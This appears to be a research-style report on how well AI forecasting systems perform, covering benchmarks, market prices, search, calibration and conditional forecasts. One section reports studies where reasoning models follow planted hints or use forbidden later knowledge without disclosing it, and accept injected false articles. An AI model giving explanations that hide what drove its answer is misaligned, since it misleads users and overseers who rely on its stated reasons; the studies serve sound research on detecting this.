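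Dominus writes under a pseudonym, so readers have to judge the analysis by its public methods and code. The main facts agree with the benchmark's own documents. The Forecasting Research Institute confirms the 0.994 correlation and says the prices are typically ten days old. Alur and colleagues' independent figures also fit the pattern. On the 76 early questions, the superforecasters scored 0.074, while the market price and the best 2024 language model both scored about 0.096.

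A forecast can be close to the market price without being copied from it. On the tournament leaderboard, one anonymous system among the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. But half of the market questions had prices below 5% or above 95%, and two good forecasters who work separately will often both say 1% when an event is very unlikely. Exact matches across a wide range of prices, like many of GPT-4.5's, are more suspicious.

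*TimeSeek* (2026) provides evidence that some models do more than follow the market. The size of each model's errors had a correlation of between 0.19 and 0.41 with the size of the market's errors on the same questions. The models came closest to the market's accuracy, or beat it, when the price was near 50%. This is partly because a forecaster can improve very little on a correct price of 2%, while a price near 50% leaves plenty of room for improvement. Even so, the pattern suggests that a second opinion from an AI is most useful when the price is near 50%.

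### The Federal Reserve test

According to Good Judgment, the AI that matched the market in the Financial Times backtest of Federal Reserve interest rate decisions had relied on market prices that it found itself. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the AI wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". In its rationale a week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed two such sources, Polymarket and CME FedWatch, which calculates probabilities from futures prices.

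Any system that starts from market prices and changes them little will roughly match the market, so this result is weak evidence of independent skill. The market was also a demanding standard. *Kalshi maintains a ‘perfect forecast record’ in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports a study in which Kalshi beat professional forecasters.

Superforecasters may have done better than the futures market at predicting Federal Reserve decisions. Good Judgment's *‘Superforecasters’ tend to beat the market* quotes the Financial Times journalist Joel Suss, who found that they beat it in 2023, in 2024 and in 2025 up to the time he wrote. Before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90% before moving closer to the others.

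That one success is weak evidence of who judged the odds better. If the market's forecast was 92%, its Brier score was 0.0064 and the superforecasters' was zero. Without a cut, the scores would have been 0.85 and 1. A forecast of 100% therefore has a better expected score than 92% only if the true chance is above 96%, and a single meeting can't establish that. The whole test covers only about 14 decisions.

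Good Judgment also argues that an AI tied to market trackers will repeat the market's overreactions. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung sharply towards no further rate increases, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. This weakness is plausible, but Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and chose the example. An AI that ignored market moves would also miss the many times traders react correctly to news.

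### What search adds

Early studies found no benefit from giving language models the news. In ForecastBench (2025), a conference presentation by the benchmark's team, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an overall Brier score of 0.122 when given market prices and a slightly worse 0.127 when given both prices and news.

Alur and colleagues found that the benefit depends on how the system searches. They compared two commercial search providers on 498 ForecastBench questions, using either three queries written in advance or agentic search.

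| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.123 |
| Provider B, three queries | 0.122 |
| Provider B, agentic search | 0.118 |
| Provider A, three queries | 0.117 |
| Provider A, agentic search | 0.114 |

The weakest method was hardly better than no search, which may help explain the early results. Market prices may explain more of them. On the 76 market questions, agentic search improved the score from 0.116 to 0.085, and the price alone produced 42% of that improvement. A price already reflects much of the news, so news adds less to a prompt that contains a price.

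Search made a much larger difference in Alur and colleagues' live test in August 2025. On the 64 markets that closed during the test, their system's Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, far better than the system without search, which must therefore have been confident in many wrong forecasts. Its model's training data ended in May 2024, about 15 months before the test. The system's recalibration step may have worsened the score, since it would turn a mistaken 80% forecast into 92% and raise that forecast's Brier score from 0.64 to 0.84.

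A sample of 64 markets is small, but the gap is so large that chance probably doesn't explain it. The researchers also compared forecasts with prices on 1,750 markets that were still open. The forecasts typically differed from the price by 23 percentage points with search and 30 without it. This is weaker evidence, because a forecast can be close to the market price and still be wrong.

There is no good evidence that any one search provider is best. Metaculus ran its own bots with different providers over three seasons in 2025 and found no significant, consistent advantage for any of them, and the leading provider changed from season to season. Provider A led in Alur and colleagues' experiment, but that was a backtest, where a provider can also score better by letting through more information published after the forecast date.

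Using several data sources may improve an AI's forecasts. In Metaculus' survey of 39 bot makers from the Fall 2025 tournament, the number of research providers a bot used had a correlation of 0.42 with its total score. Prize-winners used an average of 1.75 sources, while the others used one. However, the winners also ran their language models about 28 times per question, compared with seven times for the others. They may have done better because they put more into every part of their bots, so the survey can't show whether the extra sources themselves helped.

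### Ageing training data

A model's training data also provides background that a search may not, such as who holds which office or how often a government has kept its promises. This background goes out of date. Researchers measured the effect with Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions made from news stories. Across questions spanning four years, language models' accuracy fell by 21.5% on true-or-false questions and by 11.3% on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models relevant articles reduced the decline but did not stop it.

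The test was a backtest, so part of the decline may come from leakage, which would help the models only on questions from before their cutoffs. But the live test without search found an effect in the same direction, which leakage cannot explain.

A model's outdated knowledge can also affect what a bot searches for. If a minister resigned after the model's cutoff, the bot may search for the former minister's plans and find many articles, all out of date. A bot maker can reduce this problem by switching to newer models as they come out, but then the bot's past scores partly reflect a different system.

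### When a bot misreads its sources

A source with the right answer doesn't help an AI forecaster that can't read it. Telling the Future reports that AI forecasters have trouble with some pages that people read easily, especially those that use JavaScript, a programming language that many sites use to load their content. A person might see a table of results on such a page while the forecaster receives almost nothing. Better tools will probably fix this.

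Misunderstood numbers are harder to notice. The builder of a bot that finished ninth in Metaculus' Fall 2025 tournament traced an 80-point loss on one question to an error in units. The same bot lost about 150 points by missing ten questions completely. Other bots have submitted near-certain forecasts after mistaking open questions for resolved ones.

Many bot makers limit the damage by capping their forecasts. Suppose a bot never goes above 97%, even when its model's estimate is 99%. Under Metaculus' logarithmic scoring, the cap lowers its score by about 2 points when the event happens and raises it by about 110 when it doesn't. The cap improves the bot's average score if more than about one in 55 of these forecasts is wrong, which is a low threshold for a bot that sometimes misreads a page. In the Fall 2025 survey, prize-winners who capped their forecasts tended to score higher than those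 who didn't.

### Paid and private data

Because anyone can pay for the leading language models, companies look for an advantage in data that their competitors lack. According to the Hindustan Times, Mantic gives its AI specialized, paywalled datasets, and Preseen is trying to score news pundits on their past accuracy to decide which ones to use. Alur and colleagues' system searches both the web and Bridgewater's internal news collection.

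These sources may well improve the forecasts, but neither Mantic nor Preseen appears to have published its system's scores with and without them. Outsiders can check a secret system's accuracy, because a tournament needs only its probabilities, but they can't find out what the accuracy depends on. Alur and colleagues do not name their two search providers, so another team can't repeat the comparison. Torchcast, the company whose three entries led ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in July, uses a proprietary system with models it trained itself. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that one of the systems ahead of the superforecasters on market questions is anonymous.

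This matters to a customer whose questions differ from the tournament's. If a system does well because it has expensive data on American regulation, its record is weak evidence of how well it will forecast African elections. To judge this, a customer needs at least a list of the system's main sources and separate scores by topic.

Trading profits are a partial check on whether a system's forecasts add anything to market prices, because a trader who agrees with every price has no reason to trade. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's AI had made 6% since June on an initial $100,000 at Kalshi. One of Preseen's founders, Theo Summer, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million there in seven months, according to Hürriyet Daily News. His return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme case picked from a very large number of traders, and FutureSearch's gain over a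 few months could be luck. Profits also depend on the size and speed of a trader's bets, not just the accuracy of the forecasts.

### When many forecasters share a source

If many people rely on the same AI or the same article, they will tend to make the same errors, and averaging their forecasts won't remove them. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model trade in simulated markets on quiz questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy working alone (70.2%), and markets with up to 40 copies did no better. Between models from different families, the correlation fell to 0.40.

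Begin and colleagues attribute part of the problem to preference optimization, a stage of training in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of open models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one.

These results come from quiz questions that are meant to mislead, and the models had no access to news. The experiment therefore shows that copies of one model can share errors from training, but it doesn't measure how much a shared news source would add to those errors. Current forecasting bots may also behave differently.

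The same experiment suggests how deliberately false information affects AI systems. Begin and colleagues instructed some agents to argue or trade against the truth. When agents debated their answers, accuracy was 74% with one dishonest agent out of ten and 50% with eight, which is no better than guessing. In the markets it fell less, from 67.6% to 58.8%, perhaps because a dishonest trader has to spend money to move the price. False web pages might affect a bot as false arguments affected these agents, but a bot can compare a page with other sources, which these agents could not do.

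### When AI traders set the price

AI forecasters increasingly trade in the markets that other AI forecasters consult. Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of Mantic, told Hürriyet Daily News that customers already use Mantic's forecasts in trading decisions. Veniamin Veselovsky, a cofounder of Preseen, expects AI systems to dominate prediction markets soon. Both men sell AI forecasts and benefit if investors believe these claims, but the trading accounts of FutureSearch and Summer show that some AI trading already happens.

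One mistake could look like several independent opinions. Suppose a contract trades at 60%, and a bot reads a false report and buys until the price reaches 70%. A second bot has not found the report, but it raises its own forecast from 60% to 65% because prices are usually accurate. A user who checks the price and both bots now sees three numbers above 60%, all because of one false report.

*Foresight Arena* (2026) describes a related argument by Nechepurenko that market prices act as focal points around which traders coordinate their beliefs. According to this argument, that coordination makes prices accurate most of the time but occasionally brittle, when traders react to one another's reactions. *Machine Spirits* (2026) creates an extreme version of this feedback in a laboratory asset market. Six AI agents predict the price in each of 50 periods, and a formula calculates the actual price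 from their predictions. The agents see past prices before they predict again, so a shared belief about the price can help bring that price about.

Unlike this laboratory market, a prediction market pays according to an outside event, so anyone who knows that a price is wrong can profit by correcting it. Begin and colleagues cite a 2009 theoretical result by the economist Robin Hanson showing that attempts to manipulate a market can even make it more accurate, because they give informed traders more to gain. But this safeguard works only if some traders have independent information and enough money to act on it. If most of the money follows a few similar AI systems, there may be fewer such traders, and a wrong price could last until the outcome is known.

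None of this shows that AI trading has made real prices worse. Begin and colleagues recommend that markets consider disclosing which models traders use and monitor how closely their errors are correlated. Disclosure could give an early warning, but markets can't calculate the correlations until the forecasted events have resolved.

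## Do an AI forecaster's stated reasons show whether its probability is sound?

Most AI forecasters give a written explanation with each probability. Such a forecast can be tested in three ways: whether the explanation's facts and arguments are right, whether they produced the probability, and whether the probability is calibrated. A forecast can pass one of these tests and fail another.

Suppose a bot gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates, citing low inflation and a weak job market. Both facts may be correct even if the bot took its 70% from a prediction market, and the 70% may be well calibrated because the market is. Another bot might accurately explain how it reached its probability but have used an inflation figure from the wrong year. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for model explanations, also distinguishes whether an explanation reflects how the model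 reached its answer from whether each step is correct.

### Did the stated reasons produce the number?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this text shows what influenced an answer, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

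Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 reasoning models. Each answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, another to the model itself in an earlier conversation, and another to an answer key obtained without permission. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and disclosed the hint in their reasoning in 70% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. Models disclosed the answer key most often (79%) and their supposed earlier answer least often (36%).

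These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 75% of the hints in Young's test, perhaps because the hints were more explicit than Anthropic's. When Young judged the same responses in a second way, the overall rate rose from 70% to 83%, and the rate for the professor hint from 54% to 97%.

In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found a mention of the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A forecasting service that shows customers only a short final explanation could therefore leave out an influence that appears in the model's full reasoning.

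The hint tests closely resemble forecasts where the bot's prompt includes a market price. The bot could copy the price and cite news stories as its reasons, though it may also disclose its source, like the AI that cited market trackers in its interest rate forecasts. Most forecasts are less like the hint tests, because a bot may combine dozens of articles that each move its probability by a point or two, too many to list in a short explanation.

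Models also give misleading explanations when no hint has been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research that found such explanations in ordinary questions, where a model might argue both that X is greater than Y and that Y is greater than X. These contradictions are easy to spot, but Li and colleagues point out that a forecast has no single correct line of reasoning to check against. In their study of models told to ignore later events, the models trained to reason at length used the most knowledge of those events but wrote the cleanest-looking explanations.

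### Tests on forecasts

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested explanations of actual forecasts. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that the company Eternis trained to answer questions about future events from a set of news articles. The model gives a short answer and a probability that the answer is right. Some of the researchers work at Eternis.

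The researchers removed one article at a time from the prompt and ran each version three times. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the average probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the text of the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the original prompt. This suggests that in these cases the article influenced the forecast without affecting the stated reasons.

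Some of those 107 cases may be due to chance, however. If single runs typically vary by six points, two averages of three runs will differ by more than five points nearly a third of the time, even with identical prompts. The researchers also measured changes in the reasoning by word and character overlap, which could miss a short but important change.

In a second test, they added one false article to each of 489 prompts. The model accepted the false article and cited it on 81% of the questions, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%. On another 15%, it mentioned the article but resisted it. The explanations therefore mostly showed where the model had made a serious error of judgment, and a reader who checked the cited article could have caught it.

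In the third test, a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. On 67% of the main test questions, it gave the same answer it usually gave after reasoning, and its confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time.

This doesn't prove that the stated reasons were false. The model had already processed the articles when it gave its immediate answer, so the explanation could correctly describe the evidence behind that answer. Reasoning may also matter more in a bot that runs its own searches, because the reasoning determines which articles the bot reads.

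Even incomplete reasons can contain useful information. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts in a backtest on 1,587 ForecastBench questions. The revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3% when the second model received GPT-5.1's reasoning, but by 2.7% when it received only the probabilities.

### Do the probabilities fit together?

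Some errors show up in the probabilities alone. The chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%, and the chance of two events both happening can't be higher than the chance of either one. Anyone can check forecasts against these rules without waiting for the outcome, which is especially useful for questions that won't resolve for years.

Suppose a bot gives a 30% chance that a government will fall this year, and a 40% chance that it will fall this year and hold an early election. If the bot will trade at its own probabilities, a trader can pay it 30 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the government falls. The trader can also charge the bot 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the government falls and holds an early election. The trader then makes at least 10 cents whatever happens.

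| Outcome | Trader receives | Trader pays | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government survives | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |
| It falls without an early election | $1 | $0 | $1.10 |
| It falls and holds an early election | $1 | $1 | $0.10 |

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used this idea to measure a bot's inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its forecasts. They checked forecasts against ten logical rules, and a set of forecasts failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini, a leading reasoning model at the time, failed 58% of the checks on an event and its opposite and 24% of the checks on two events happening together. The rates were similar on questions generated from news articles.

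More consistent models also tended to be more accurate. Across the forecasters, overall inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Error rates on a general knowledge test predicted accuracy less well, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.55. But the study covered a limited set of models, and better models may simply be better at both forecasting and logic.

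Some rules predicted accuracy much better than others. Under one of the best, the chance of A times the chance of B if A happens must equal the chance of both. Violations of this rule correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. For the rule about an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A bot that answers 50% to everything satisfies the rule about opposites without any skill, but it breaks the multiplication rule because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

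Newer models still give inconsistent forecasts. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 web search and asked it separately about related versions of each question. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 percentage points. For questions with three or more possible outcomes, the total was typically off by about 47 points. These figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses extra weight.

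*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), by contrast, found that most models were highly consistent on the benchmark Prophet Arena. The format may explain the difference, since a model that gives all its probabilities in one answer can make them add up. Separate answers are harder to coordinate, particularly if they come from different models. In an example from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), the probabilities of three parties winning New York's 2026 election for governor added up to 133% (83%, 26% and 24%).

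A failed check shows that at least one probability is wrong, but not which one. Yuan and colleagues describe a bot that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Changing both to 45% removes the contradiction. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast wrong while bringing the second closer to the truth.

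Consistency alone therefore does little to improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues made GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more consistent without reliably making them more accurate. In Yuan and colleagues' test, the smallest adjustment that removed every contradiction improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts made the score 4% worse. The second model gained 9.3% from reading explanations of logically related questions, but it gained nearly as much, 8.9%, from reading ten explanations of the same question, so most of the gain came from having more reasoning to read.

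### Repeated runs and rewordings

Yuan and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 ten times on each question, and averaging the runs improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142. This gain implies that a single run typically lands about 10 or 11 percentage points from the model's average over many runs of the same question. Someone who asks once and gets 60% could easily have got 50% or 70%, each with a plausible explanation.

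Averaging forecasts across runs also shows which contradictions are random. It removed 76% of the squared error in forecasts of an event and its opposite, but only 21% for sets of three or more outcomes. The inconsistency in these larger sets must come largely from an error that repeats from run to run, such as giving each outcome too high a probability when considering it alone.

Rewording a question changes the forecast too. In the 2024 tests, o1-mini failed more than half of the checks that compared two wordings of the same question, though some of those failures were probably ordinary variation between runs. Reversing a question can also affect accuracy. GPT-5.1's Brier score was 0.152 on the original ForecastBench questions but 0.176 when asked whether the same events would not happen. A perfectly consistent forecaster would score the same on both.

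The model's stated confidence may not reflect this instability. Sarfati and colleagues raised Eternis-Forecaster 8B's temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The share of runs that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but the model's average stated confidence stayed near 50% and its accuracy stayed at about 37%. A user can learn more about the model's uncertainty by running it several times than by reading its confidence in one answer.

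### Are AI forecasts too confident or too cautious?

Recent studies disagree about how models' forecasts are biased because they test different models and kinds of question. Alur and colleagues found that language models' forecasts were too close to 50%, but Eternis-Forecaster 8B was overconfident. Answers it gave with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those it gave with 75% confidence were right only 44% of the time. Below 50%, its confidence was nearly accurate. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the average forecasts of seven model versions for football matches showed no consistent bias in either direction.

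Even when a model's confidence is poorly calibrated, it can help distinguish easier predictions from harder ones. In the football study, the result that a model rated most likely happened in 50% of the matches where its stated confidence was lowest and 73% of those where it was highest.

Recalibration can correct forecasts that are consistently too confident or too cautious. One method, Platt scaling, multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a slope and adds an offset. With a slope of 1.5 and no offset, an 80% forecast becomes 89%, because odds of 4 to 1 become 4<sup>1.5</sup> to 1, or 8 to 1. A 20% forecast becomes 11%. A slope below one makes forecasts more cautious. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also tries a separate offset for each source of questions, which makes sense if a bot is too optimistic about, say, share prices but not elections.

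Metaculus measured a gain of 0.016 Brier points on yes-or-no questions, about half the gap between the public's median forecast and the superforecasters' on ForecastBench. That is substantial for such a simple step. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was only 0.005.

The same correction can make another system's forecasts worse. When Yuan and colleagues applied the AIA Forecaster's slope of about 1.73 to single GPT-5.1 forecasts, the Brier score became 1.7% worse. This may be because the AIA Forecaster averages ten drafts, which pulls its forecasts towards 50% and leaves more for the correction to undo. A bot maker should estimate the slope again after changing the model or the scaffold.

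Recalibration also can't repair an individual bad forecast, because the formula uses only the probability. Suppose one bot gives 80% after careful research and another gives 80% because it misread a date. A slope of 1.5 raises both to 89%, even though the second forecast is still based on the misread date. The correction may still improve forecasts on average over many questions.

To get better confidence estimates, Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe, a small program that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is right. The probe was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 4.4 percentage points rather than 9.3. But the two were about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial systems don't have.

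### Can readers judge a forecast by its reasons?

Human explanations can be misleading too. A person may arrive at 70% by intuition, then look for arguments to support it. The cause of a human forecast is also harder to test, because researchers can rerun a model without a particular article but can't make a person forget one.

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people's explanations of their forecasts predict the forecasts' accuracy. They used 55,463 forecasts with written explanations from a 2011–2015 tournament. A language model scored each explanation for 60 patterns, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying the problem, and a formula combined the scores.

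The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts and 0.51 with the accuracy of forecasters over a season. It was better at identifying weak forecasters than at identifying the very best. Accuracy in the previous year was the best guide to how good a forecaster was, but the explanation was more informative than the forecaster's record for judging a single forecast. Even so, a correlation of 0.19 leaves most of the difference in accuracy between forecasts unexplained.

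People did worse than the language model at judging the same explanations. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the model's score. They tended to rate longer explanations higher, but length had almost no relationship with accuracy. In a separate, newer set of forecasts, human ratings tracked the accuracy of individual forecasts about as well as the model's score did.

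The method may work less well on explanations written by bots. Bot makers often instruct their models to cite base rates and consider both sides, so the explanation for a bad forecast may contain the same signs of careful reasoning as the explanation for a good one. Length is an even poorer guide, because a model can easily produce a long explanation.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether explanations help people spot an AI forecaster's bad forecasts. A researcher could test this by showing people a mix of good and bad forecasts, giving explanations to only half the participants, and checking whether that half rejected more of the bad forecasts without rejecting more of the good ones. Asking whether people liked or trusted the explanations would not answer the question. Grading the reasoning alone would not answer it either, because even the assistant with deliberately biased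 instructions improved people's forecasts in the 2023 experiment.

Asking a bot to review its own forecasts is not a reliable way to check them. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents reviewed their picks after each match. The worst agent at spotting its own errors labeled 36% of its wrong picks as incorrect, and the best labeled 86%.

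### Is a track record enough?

A user may not need to understand how a bot works if its forecasts have been well calibrated over several hundred questions. That record is a good reason to take the next forecast seriously. Doctors similarly prescribe drugs that have worked in trials, even if nobody fully understands how they work. By this argument, a long record is better evidence than a persuasive explanation, because the explanation may have little to do with how the bot reached its number.

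The usual reply is that a track record describes past conditions, and users can't tell from it when those conditions change. Suppose a bot has an average Brier score of 0.10 over 500 questions, and then one of its main data sources stops updating. If it scores 0.40 on the next 20 questions, its overall average rises only to 0.112. That average still looks good, even though the bot's current forecasts are worse than answering 50% every time.

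Sarfati and colleagues found that performance can change considerably with the source of the questions. On a set based on Al Jazeera's news coverage, the average gap between Eternis-Forecaster 8B's stated confidence and its accuracy was 17.8 percentage points, nearly double the gap on the main test. Its confidence was also little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe's average gap grew too, from 4.4 points to 14. Xu and colleagues list calibration under changed conditions among the problems that future research needs to solve.

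An explanation can reveal some of these changes before the score does. If a bot bases its forecast on the plans of a minister who resigned last week, a reader who follows the news can reject that forecast immediately, even if the bot has a good record. But the reader can't detect an outdated article that influenced the forecast if the explanation doesn't mention it.

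## Does accuracy in tournaments carry over to the questions decision-makers ask?

Tournament organizers choose questions they can score, so each one needs a deadline, usually within a few months, and an outcome that anyone can look up. ForecastBench uses public records to resolve its dataset questions. Good Judgment complains that public records settle even some of the benchmark's market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

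Decision-makers often need answers to questions unlike those in tournaments. For example, the 2026 Metaculus Cup included a question about the price of Brent crude oil, but an energy ministry might want to know whether to pay for more oil storage.

| | Tournament question | Ministry's question |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | What will Brent crude cost on a given date? | Would extra storage make a serious fuel shortage less likely over the next ten years? |
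| Wait for the outcome | Weeks or months | Up to ten years |
| How to settle it | Look up the published price | Agree on what counts as "serious" |
| Useful information | Mostly public | Also private, such as fuel companies' stocks |
| Past cases | Daily prices | Very few shortages |
| Role of the person asking | Observer | Makes the choice that the question is about |

Someone also has to turn the ministry's concern into a precise question. Good Judgment's *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions* argues that language models still write questions too unclear to forecast. Toby Shevlane of Mantic told Hürriyet Daily News that the most advanced models can now write their own questions, but he did not say how good those questions are.

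### Conditional questions

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming another happens, such as the chance of a fuel shortage if the Strait of Hormuz closes. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions around late 2025. According to Astral Codex Ten, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand how conditional questions work.

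Experts at the institute told the blog that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, though they expect it to improve gradually. They would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute does not appear to have published the test, so outsiders can't judge how large it was or which models it covered. The institute is preparing a new benchmark.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because the condition often isn't met. If a strait has a 5% chance of closing, there is a 95% chance that a forecast of what would follow the closure can't be scored. At that rate, a researcher would need about 2,000 questions to get 100 scored forecasts.

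A simulation avoids this problem. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. They stopped each game at turn 60, gave language models a written report on it, and asked about later turns. They could copy the saved game, change one thing, and play on to get the outcome. In one test they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they added 500 gold to its treasury.

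For all nine models in the main comparison, forecasts revised after the model was told about the change were closer on average to what happened in the altered game than the original forecasts, by 0.013 to 0.062. But Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.360 when told about the switch to a republic, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Its score was 0.165 when the question included an "if" clause that changed nothing, so the wording alone did not cause the decline.

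These results could be consistent if a new government makes a game much harder to predict and models adjust in the right direction but not far enough. Lee and colleagues present the tests as a demonstration, not a full measurement of conditional forecasting. Freeciv's computer players also follow fixed rules, while real governments and companies can react in new ways.

### When a correct probability misleads

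Even a perfect conditional forecast may not tell a decision-maker what to do. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives the example of a policymaker deciding whether to back a legal pause on training the most advanced AI models. The writer asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance that AI would cause an event with more than $1 billion in damage. The model gave 62% if Congress passed a pause by the end of 2026 and 8% if it did not.

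In the model's explanation, a pause had only a 1.5% chance of passing, and Congress would probably pass one only after a severe shock, which would also make large damage more likely. The explanation included no claim that a pause would cause disasters. The invented numbers below show how a shock could link a pause to large damage across 10,000 equally likely futures.

| | Futures | Disasters | Rate |
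|---|---|---|---|
| Shock, pause | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| Shock, no pause | 500 | 400 | 80% |
| No shock, pause | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| No shock, no pause | 8,900 | 356 | 4% |

In this example, a pause reduces the risk by a quarter whether or not there is a shock. But disasters happen in about half of the futures with a pause (303 of 600) and in 8% of those without one (756 of 9,400), because most pauses follow a shock. Both percentages are correct, but a policymaker who mistook them for the effect of a pause would reject a policy that, if adopted in every future, would cut the number of disasters from 1,160 to 870.

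The energy ministry has the same problem. Governments tend to buy more oil storage when they expect trouble, so storage and shortages may be correlated even if storage prevents some shortages.

One remedy is to compare futures that are alike in every important respect except the decision, as in the rows of the table. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI makes this practical. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast but manageable for a bot. The method still fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor, and the blog reports no known studies of how well it works.

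FutureSearch sells a different remedy. Its software prompts the AI to imagine advising the decision-maker and to forecast the outcome of each option separately, including how other people would react. The company says this works when a specific person is deciding and that person provides the background, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A grant application usually meets all four conditions, but the ministry's storage plan may not, because several departments might negotiate over it for years. FutureSearch acknowledges that it has not solved the AI pause example.

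FutureSearch says its decision forecasts appear to work as well as a great human adviser's, but it bases this on reading the AI's reasoning. It gives no accuracy results for these forecasts, and the accuracy record it cites is for ordinary ones. In its customer guide, *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, it does warn customers to use the decision tool rather than the conditional one for anything they control.

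### Long horizons

If a ministry asks for a ten-year forecast in 2026, it can't score the answer until 2036, long after the developer has replaced the model. Astral Codex Ten mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, but that study tested people, not AI. The ideal test would ask an AI with no knowledge of recent decades to forecast them, but telling a current model to ignore what it knows doesn't remove that knowledge.

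The Freeciv simulation gives a rough idea of how accuracy declines as forecasts reach further ahead. The nine models' average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead, 0.287 at 150 turns and 0.264 at 210 turns. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average at 150 and 210 turns.

More capable models may do worse at long range. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models the start of a series with accelerating growth and asked for a range of possible later values. In 50 simulated epidemics where growth eventually stopped after a public health intervention, general capability had a correlation of −0.62 with forecast quality, so more capable models tended to do worse. When the series grew by steady amounts before falling, the correlation was +0.61.

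Merrill and colleagues explain that stronger models are better at detecting rapid growth and therefore project it further. The same thing happened with real data on Covid-19, house prices, hyperinflation and measles. For American measles outbreaks before the vaccine, stronger models were more accurate than weaker ones two weeks ahead but less accurate 16 weeks ahead. In a forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation, but its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

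Most of these tests hid what the numbers measured, which a forecasting bot would normally know. When the Covid-19 tests named the country and start date, the result reversed and stronger models did better, although they may have remembered the course of the pandemic. Naming the subject made no difference for hyperinflation.

Yes-or-no questions can hide large errors in a model's numerical estimates. Suppose a question asks whether an epidemic will exceed 10,000 cases. A model that expects 20,000 cases and one that expects 20 million might both answer 99%, and they would then get the same Brier score whatever happened. But a health ministry using these estimates to order vaccines would buy far more if it relied on the second model.

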